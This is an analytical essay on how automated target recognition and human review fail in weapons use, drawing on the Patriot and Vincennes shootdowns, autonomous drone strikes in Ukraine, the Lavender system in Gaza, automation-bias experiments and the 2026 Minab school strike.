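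Fixing one weakness in a detector can create another, because retraining can change the network's answers to any input, including those it used to get right. Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on civilian drone footage. One detector's score on images from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on images from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. Testers who checked only the view that engineers were trying to improve would have missed this drop.

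An updated model therefore needs a new test, including in the conditions where the old one worked. The test needs fresh images, because if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same 30,000 cases, those cases have in effect become training data and the 3/n rule no longer applies. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the Maven team calling suppliers to have algorithms retrained overnight for Ukraine. That may be acceptable when analysts check the output, but each update to a weapon that fires by itself would leave its error rate unproven until someone had tested it again.

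### Narrower tasks and places

Defenders of these weapons can reply that if commanders restrict a weapon to one kind of target in one kind of place, the data it processes will be closer to its test data. The radar experiments support this, since networks that did badly with new angles or scenes did well with familiar ones. So does Maven's recovery in Ukraine after training on local images. The argument is stronger for a Harpy, which searches for known radar signals, than for a weapon that searches for vehicles in general, though a new type of radar would differ from the Harpy's test conditions too.

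Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works in massive offensives, when targets are not camouflaged. His company makes semi-autonomous drones that leave the final strike to an operator. His claim fits the results of Stein and colleagues, but he is a manufacturer and gave no test data.

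The legal scholar Joshua Hughes accepts that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, could recognise targets lawfully in some very narrow circumstances. But he opposes using it to recognise targets in fully autonomous weapons unless it can account for context and people can understand its decisions. The radar results give some support to requiring that people understand the decisions, because the ordinary test scores did not reveal that the networks were relying on the ground.

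The US military is considering a different kind of restriction for a war in the Pacific. In her conversation with Bateman, Manson describes the argument that once commercial ships have had time to leave a section of sea, anything still there is probably hostile, so a weapon could attack without identifying the exact ship. Waiting for commercial ships to leave would raise the base rate of hostile ships and make a wrong shot less likely, but it would not improve the classifier. Manson reports that target recognition on board American drones has not been successful so far, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The weapon's safety would therefore depend mainly on whether civilian ships had left and whether American forces could stay out of its way.

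## What happened when weapons acted on their own classification

In the spring of 2003, crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, were watching for a handful of Iraqi missiles among tens of thousands of flights by their own side over Iraq. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air and its computer classifies them. The battery can then launch interceptor missiles, either automatically or on the crew's command. In less than two weeks, Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

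### A Tornado classified as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of a British inquiry, describes what happened next. A Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery crew's screen showed one flying straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

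A crew decided to launch, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon. But nearly everything the crew knew about the object came from the computer's classification.

The inquiry named eight contributory factors. Two were the rules for firing in self-defence and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without a working transponder, the device that answers such queries. The other six were:

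| Part of the chain | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Target profile | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq |
| Encrypted reply | The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about |
| Unencrypted reply | The battery had not loaded the codes for this second kind of query |
| View of the wider sky | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US |
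| Flight route | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| Crew | Training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms |

The two kinds of reply may not have been independent checks. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause of the fault. If the whole transponder lost power, the Tornado couldn't have answered either query, and loading the missing codes would not have saved it.

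Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry thought that the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting looked dangerous to the battery's crew, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. They also had little other information to go on. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew were working apart from their headquarters and could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

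US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the aircraft. It concluded that the Tornado's transponder failure had led the Patriot to misidentify the jet and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more complete, because a missing reply was only one of the classification criteria, and tighter criteria might have spared the jet even without a reply.

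### The Hornet and the phantom missiles

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. An operator then fired two interceptors, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported, when the findings came out 20 months later, that a military investigation had traced the mistake to operators at two Patriot batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

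The computer made other mistakes that did not lead to a shot. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot battery, said the screens showed incoming ballistic missiles that turned out to be American aircraft or nothing at all. His account appears in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short article about a *60 Minutes* investigation. If he is right, the computer was wrong more often than the two shootdowns suggest, and crews must have held fire on at least some of its false alarms, though nobody has published a count of them.

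John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at a general's request. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the Patriot misclassified aircraft. Engineers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the Army did not teach crews about it. Crews kept believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, an automation bias that their superiors had encouraged.

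Patriot officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's investigators judged the Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

Firing late or not at all can be as deadly as firing at the wrong object. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made the system's tracking less precise the longer it ran (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). A crew under a real missile attack would have needed the same fast reactions that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

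### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Patriot operated largely automatically, which made sense for a heavy missile attack, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But in 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio the board put at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

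It also pointed out that about 60 Patriot units were watching those flights, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. Two wrong shots would then mean fewer than one per million observations, or about one per 20,000 flights.

Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriots, two of which hit friendly aircraft, so precision was 9 out of 11, or 82%. Under Bayes' rule, the precision of any alarm depends heavily on how many real targets there are. The next table keeps the two mistakes fixed and assumes that the Patriots engaged every missile Iraq fired at them.

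| Enemy missiles | Friendly aircraft hit | Share of engagements that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 9 (the actual number) | 2 | 82% |
| 90 | 2 | 98% |

Counts differ slightly. *60 Minutes* reported that Patriots attacked friendly targets three times out of 12. In the third friendly-fire incident in the Defense Science Board's account, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The programme may have included that incident in its three.

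Two shootdowns are also too few to establish a rate. An average of about 0.2 to 7 per campaign of this size could plausibly have produced two in this one. If the Army wanted an average of one shootdown in ten such campaigns, the Patriot could shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft per 410,000 flights. By the 3/n rule for tests with no errors, showing that it met this standard would take about 1.2 million friendly flights without a shootdown, 30 times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

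Better identification would help more than better statistics. The board found that the encrypted query system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever gathered enough support to fix it. The board also found that air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It wanted aircraft to have safe return corridors and crews to have more control over major actions.

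The crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to hold fire, though, so more control would not have been enough. They lacked a second source of information and a reason to doubt the one they had.

### When the data were right and the crew was wrong

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American warship had killed far more people after misreading accurate data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis system, which combines a radar with computers that track objects and guide missiles, followed the airliner as it climbed.

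The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. One operator had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The captain authorised two missiles, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

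The US Navy's investigation into the USS Vincennes's 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 concluded that the Aegis system had worked as designed. It attributed the mistake largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to interpret what they heard as confirming one. The analysts who followed a white Corolla in Kabul before the US drone strike of August 2021 made a similar mistake, though they had far more time.

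Neither the Tornado nor the airliner gave any sign of hostility that a careful observer could have relied on, but the errors arose at different points. In Kuwait, the Patriot's computer misclassified the jet and the crew accepted the classification. In the strait, the sensors measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but people mistook its climb for a dive. A program that followed the recorded altitude would not have made that mistake, though it could still have shot down the airliner if its target profile had been as broad as the Patriot's.

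Human and machine failures are also hard to separate completely in the Vincennes case. The ship's displays gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare successive readings in the middle of a gun battle. In a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Hawley returned to the Patriot shootdowns and described their causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures, a description that also fits the Vincennes.

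Friendly-fire shootdowns have continued, and their causes are hard to establish from the outcome alone. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both pilots ejected safely, and the incident was still under investigation when Fabey reported it in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated another non-fatal shootdown, over Kuwait in 2026, as a warning about automated weapons, while a veteran who had served in Kuwait told the magazine he was puzzled by how it could have happened. When an automated system shoots down an aircraft, only the recorded data can show whether the cause was like that of the Tornado shootdown or that of Flight 655.

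### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

According to Ukrainian investigators, Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without a crew overseeing the computer's targeting. The New York Times published their findings in August 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article, describes a group of about six Molniya drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that carry explosives. None was transmitting radio signals.

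According to the investigators, one of the drones was programmed to fly to a particular petrol station and then find its exact target with its camera and an onboard computer. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone's makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. It never reached one because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets had been running for her life, according to ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*.

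Nobody outside Russia watched the drone make a decision. Investigators inferred that it was autonomous from wreckage, including that of other Molniyas that had struck the city, and their evidence varies in strength:

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas and no radio signals | No pilot was steering the drone by radio | It may have been flying to fixed coordinates |
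| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse images in flight | It may have used them only to navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | It found its way by comparing them with the ground below | How it chose a target |
| Code that listed kinds of object to attack | It could select a target by itself | Whether it had recognised anything before it crashed |

The code is the strongest evidence, because a drone that only flew to coordinates would not need it. Investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. However, the wreckage that Ukrainian officials showed reporters came from two other drones, and the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, which sell for a few hundred dollars, but this does not establish what software was on them.

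Ukrainian specialists were already expecting autonomous drones. On 3 July, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) relayed a warning from a specialist known as "Flash" that Russia was using them in large numbers against Zaporizhzhia. Such expectations can affect how people interpret ambiguous wreckage, but the investigators also had hardware and code to check, and their conclusion is probably right. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports it only as what experts believe.

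The deaths are much weaker evidence about classification. According to the investigators, the drone killed people because it could not fly round a building. It may not have started looking for a tank yet, or it may have recognised one correctly and flown straight at it with a wall in the way. It could also have mistaken something else for a tank, which would make the strike a false positive, but nobody has shown that it did.

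Even a perfect classifier might not have saved anyone. If the drone had found a propane tank, it would have blown up the tank at a petrol station with people nearby. The profile described an object that burns well and included nothing about who was using the station or standing nearby.

The strike is also hard to classify under the definitions of an autonomous weapon, because people chose the petrol station and the drone was to choose a tank within it. A diplomat who regarded the station as the specific target could say that people had determined it, while one who focused on the last few hundred metres would say that the weapon was selecting its own target.

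### "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut

Ukraine appears to have gone further two years earlier. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked any targets they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video.

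Piloted drones flown there afterwards showed what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and the Ukrainians concluded that the ten quadcopters had destroyed them.

The only source for the story is the manufacturer, Kokhanovskyy. Ukraine has not confirmed it and, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is unlikely to, since its official policy keeps a person in the final decision to attack. Kokhanovskyy wants that policy relaxed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, as Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes, so he has a commercial interest in showing that autonomy works. But he was also admitting to something his government's rules prohibit, which seems unlikely to win its favour. The test probably took place, but what the drones did in it is much less certain.

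If the two soldiers and the truck were three separate hits, seven drones are unaccounted for. The published account is consistent with any share of correct attacks from 30%, if all seven attacked something harmless, to 100%, if all seven crashed or ran out of power without attacking.

Even the three hits are uncertain. Bodies and burnt-out trucks are common on that front line, and artillery or a piloted drone could have caused the damage. Photographs of the same ground just before the test would have helped, but nobody has published any. Nobody knows how many soldiers the drones flew past either, so their sensitivity, like their precision, is unknown.

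Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones saw would be dead. His colleague Ihor Matviyuk is less confident, because he thinks camouflage hides most targets from such software. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that it is unclear how well the drones chose their targets compared with human pilots, and that sending them to attack anything in an area risks hitting civilians or friendly troops. Such a test relies almost entirely on the choice of area to distinguish soldiers from everyone else.

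### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An earlier claim about autonomous killing is even harder to assess. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons had attacked the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces in Libya the year before. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, among the weapons and said that such systems could attack without a data link to their operator.

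The panel did not describe any particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose a victim, or say that a Kargu-2 acting alone had killed anyone. Many news reports nevertheless presented its account as the first case of a robot deciding to kill a person. The manufacturer, STM, has maintained that an operator must approve an attack on a person.

The question remains open, and wreckage may not answer it. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, which ruled out a pilot on a radio link. But a drone that can fly with or without an operator's control carries the same equipment either way, so investigators would need its log or a credible witness to know which mode it was in on a given day.

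### Strikes that nobody saw

The British inquiry into the Tornado had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Vincennes had recordings of its radar measurements. Investigators could therefore compare what the sensors detected with what people believed, and find where the process failed.

A drone that cuts its link and explodes may leave no operator logs or video. Small Wars Journal warns that this makes it very hard to tell whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible, and easier for an army to deny a violation. Suppose villagers find a farmer dead beside his tractor after such an attack. The drone may have classified the tractor as a military truck, or aimed at a real truck and missed. It may have drifted outside its assigned area, or someone may have set the area wrongly. The crater could look the same in every case, but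 each error would need a different fix.

The surviving evidence also comes from a biased sample. The Molniyas that Ukrainian officials could examine more or less intact were ones that had failed to explode. If these tended to be older or to carry different software, their computers would be a poor guide to those in the drones that worked.

Armies notice some mistakes more easily than others. The coalition knew which aircraft were its own, so it could not mistake the loss of a Tornado for a success. If an unobserved drone kills a civilian behind enemy lines, the army that launched it may never hear of the death, or may count the victim as a fighter. So if a weapon has few known errors, it may be accurate, or nobody may have looked for its mistakes.

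Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage a failing system can do depends on how long a person takes to notice and correct it, and that many weapons with the same flaw could fail together. If an army launches 100 drones a day and 5% attack something harmless, reviewing all of the day's strikes each evening would let it stop after about five mistakes. If the first reliable report took a month to arrive, there would be about 150.

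## How human approval of machine-selected targets works and fails

An army that sends out unmonitored drones learns of their mistakes afterwards or not at all. A decision support system only proposes targets, so the person who must approve an attack has a chance to catch a mistake before anyone is killed.

### What a reviewer needs

The number of wrong strikes that go ahead depends on the software and on the reviewer:

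false positives that survive review = false positives proposed × share the reviewer misses

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who misses 10% of the errors lets 10 wrong strikes go ahead, and one who misses 90% lets 90 go ahead. Both would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every target.

To catch the software's mistakes, a reviewer first needs information that the software did not use, because reviewing the same data tends to repeat them. An analyst who misjudges 5% of people picked at random might misjudge most of the civilians the software flags, since those civilians look most like fighters in that data.

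Reviewers also need time, and faster software can take it away from them:

seconds per case = reviewers × hours worked × 3,600 / cases

Ten reviewers working eight hours a day have almost five minutes for each target if software proposes 1,000 a day, but only 29 seconds if it proposes 10,000. Suppose the old software proposed 1,000 targets a day and was wrong about 10% of them, while its replacement proposes 10,000 and is wrong about 5%. If the time pressure raises the share of errors that reviewers miss from 20% to 60%, wrong strikes rise from 20 a day to 300.

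A reviewer must also have the authority to refuse. If reviewers have to justify each refusal to a superior but never an approval, approving is the easier choice when they are unsure.

More accurate software can make reviewers less alert, because they seldom see a mistake. Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If target reviewers behaved the same way, and the software were wrong half the time, they would let through 35 wrong strikes per 1,000 proposals. If it were wrong 1% of the time, they would let through three. The more accurate software would still be much safer, but reviewers would catch only 70% of its errors, compared with 93% for the less accurate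 software.

### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes a review process that had almost none of these things. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham how the army used Lavender, a decision support system, in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. People approved and carried out the strikes; Lavender could not attack anyone itself.

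According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had given examples of such characteristics, including changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

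People whom Lavender scored above a threshold became potential targets. The list's length depended on where commanders set that threshold, and at its peak it had up to 37,000 names. One officer recalled that under a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, adds that the training data had included some civil defence workers.

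About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had chosen someone. One officer told Abraham that he had "zero added-value as a human." He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man, since the armed groups had no known female operatives.

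The 10% error rate is the share of people on the list who did not belong there, so precision was 90%. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly listed. This estimate assumes that the sample represented the whole list, that the threshold did not change, and that the staff who checked the sample made no mistakes.

| Assumption | People wrongly listed |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10% of 37,000 | 3,700 |
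| The sample had 300 names, 30 of them wrong, so the true rate was probably 7% to 14% | 2,600 to 5,200 |
| 10% were wrong, and a fifth of the other names belonged to members with no combat role | About 10,400 |

The last row is an invented example of a real problem. The sample measured whether someone was affiliated with Hamas, not whether they had a continuing combat role.

None of these figures is a death toll. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and nobody has published how many people it did attack. A strike on one wrongly listed man could also kill many others. A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home. The army often bombed listed men at home, though sometimes the man had left before the bomb fell. Officers said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

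Checking that a target was male could have removed only some of the mistakes. At best, if half of the 3,700 wrongly listed people were women, the check would have halved the number of mistakes and raised the odds of a correct target from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. But most of the wrongly listed people the officers described, such as police officers or men who shared a militant's name, would have passed the check.

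The army could have checked each name for longer. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 names comes to about 206 hours of work. Ten minutes each would have taken about 6,200 hours, or a month for 20 officers working ten hours a day. The extra time would have helped only if the officers had used it to consult evidence that Lavender had not already scored.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, notes that Israel also said its wider targeting process subjects targets to the same verification as it would without such software. Wolf treats the facts as disputed and uses Lavender only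 as an illustration.

The official procedure may well require what the military says it does, but the officers were describing practice in the early weeks of a war. A 20-second check cannot be an independent examination. Accounts from six people who say they took part are better evidence of what happened than a description of the rules, but they cannot establish how widespread the practice was. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would settle much of this, but the military has not released any.

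### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

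People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an army's reviewers more trusting without making them much better at spotting mistakes. However, the participants were members of the public, and identifying a plane on a screen put nobody at risk.

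*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes an experiment that came closer to a decision to kill. More than 500 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to classify it and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases.

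Suppose that when a person and the machine disagree, the person is right 70% of the time but gives in 60% of the time. The person's final decision is then right in only 46% of disagreements (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), which is worse than tossing a coin.

Professional experience helps, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

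| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the software was right, so an army that tested its reviewers only on correct proposals could not tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2024). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI. On average the AI made the experts more accurate, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

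The timing of the machine's advice may matter too. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI impaired people's judgements more if they saw it before deciding than if they saw it afterwards. A military reviewer who records an assessment before seeing the software's score should therefore catch more of its mistakes. In the 20-second checks, however, officers started from a list of people whom Lavender had already marked.

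These studies used different tasks, so their percentages do not give a miss rate for target reviewers. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that standard evaluations of AI reveal little about how it performs in rushed, hierarchical settings such as military operations. An officer reviewing a real strike might be more careful than a volunteer at a screen, but might be less careful if a commander is waiting for a quick answer.

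### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault, although as of June the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. The missiles were Tomahawks, which in a strike like this fly to a location that people have chosen, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

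The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post show that a wall had separated the two since 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg the main military database still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. Some analysts had noticed the changes, and one recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database.

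*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, gives the most detailed summary of the Bloomberg findings and lists several causes besides AI. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Project Maven, a decision support system with software from Palantir, to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours.

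Some of the staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

If these accounts are right, a kind of automation bias contributed to the deaths. The staff relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to make, and each side could assume that the other had done it. This differs from trusting a wrong score.

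Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that sources blamed people. According to Futurism, officials told the New York Times that bombing the school was "human error" regardless of how the target had been selected. That account is compatible with Bloomberg's later findings. People failed to update the record, and software may have helped it reach a missile crew faster than anyone could check it.

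Nobody has published evidence that a classifier labelled the school as a military site, or that Maven put it on the target list or ranked it. It is also unclear how much time the people who approved the strike had, and whether any of them looked at a recent image. More time with the same record might not have changed their decision because, as Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target without comparing new satellite photographs with old ones.

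Better evidence was easy to find. A 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings at the bombed Iranian girls' school, which had a website and had been active online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

The full inquiry could resolve some of the open questions. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect publication before 3 November, although the report had been nearly finished for months. According to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, intelligence analysts had not begun a standard review by early July, though such a review normally starts immediately after a noteworthy strike.

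### The argument about speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. The claims are consistent, but the speed makes the promise less reassuring, because a person may still need half an hour to find out who uses a building after software has assembled a file on it in seconds.

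In the first 38 days of the war, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets, according to White House figures cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about one every four minutes. Many people worked in parallel, and planners had probably prepared some of the targets long before, so the average does not show how much time people had for each decision. Even if 99.9% of the targets had been correct, at least 13 would have been wrong.

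Witnesses at a hearing on military AI warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time they have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held the hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions.

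Some retired commanders see more benefit than danger. General Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air campaign against Iraq in 1991, says the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the process that leads to a strike. That distinction is less clear in practice than on an organisation chart when software proposes a thousand targets and officers refuse almost none. One would have to know how many wrong proposals the officers catch to tell whether the software supports or controls the decision.

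### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Catching a mistaken alert is not enough if the person who acts on it never hears that it was wrong. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, with an empty bag of Doritos. The school's cameras used Omnilert's gun-detection software, which classified what he was holding as a possible gun.

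Omnilert said its review team had verified the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal did not realise it had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon.

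The software could only raise an alert, and people made every decision after that. The first reviewers looked at the same picture as the software and accepted its mistake. The second caught it, yet armed police still came. The formula for review therefore needs another term. If reviewers miss a share m of the mistakes, and a share k of their cancellations fails to reach whoever acts, the share that gets through is:

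m + (1 − m) × k

With m at 10% and k at 5%, 14.5% of mistakes get through. The risk is higher when an alert goes to many people at once and the cancellation goes to only some of them. Omnilert said its system had operated as designed, which may be true of the software but is a poor description of the whole arrangement. An army could reduce k by making the order to attack depend on an approval that a cancellation automatically withdraws.

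### Checking a target before approval

Lawyers and engineers have proposed checks that start well before a reviewer sees a name. Wolf divides the use of a decision support system into stages and argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to each one. Abraham's sources reported the mistakes in the table below.

| Stage | What has to be settled | Mistake reported with Lavender |
|---|---|---|
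| Legal qualification | Which groups of people or objects are lawful targets | A broad definition of a Hamas operative |
| Method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will classify them | Adopting the list without reading the raw intelligence |
| Features | Which characteristics count as evidence | Police officers whose communications resembled militants' |
| Classification | Which individuals belong to the group | A man with the same name and nickname as a militant |
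| Identification and location | Whether this is that individual, and where he is now | A militant's phone that now belonged to someone else |

With time and a second source, a final reviewer can catch a man mistaken for a target with the same name, but can't correct a target definition that is too broad, because every police officer on the list would fit it. Wolf concludes that human oversight remains essential, but that armies can, and sometimes must, also take precautions that do not depend on the operator.

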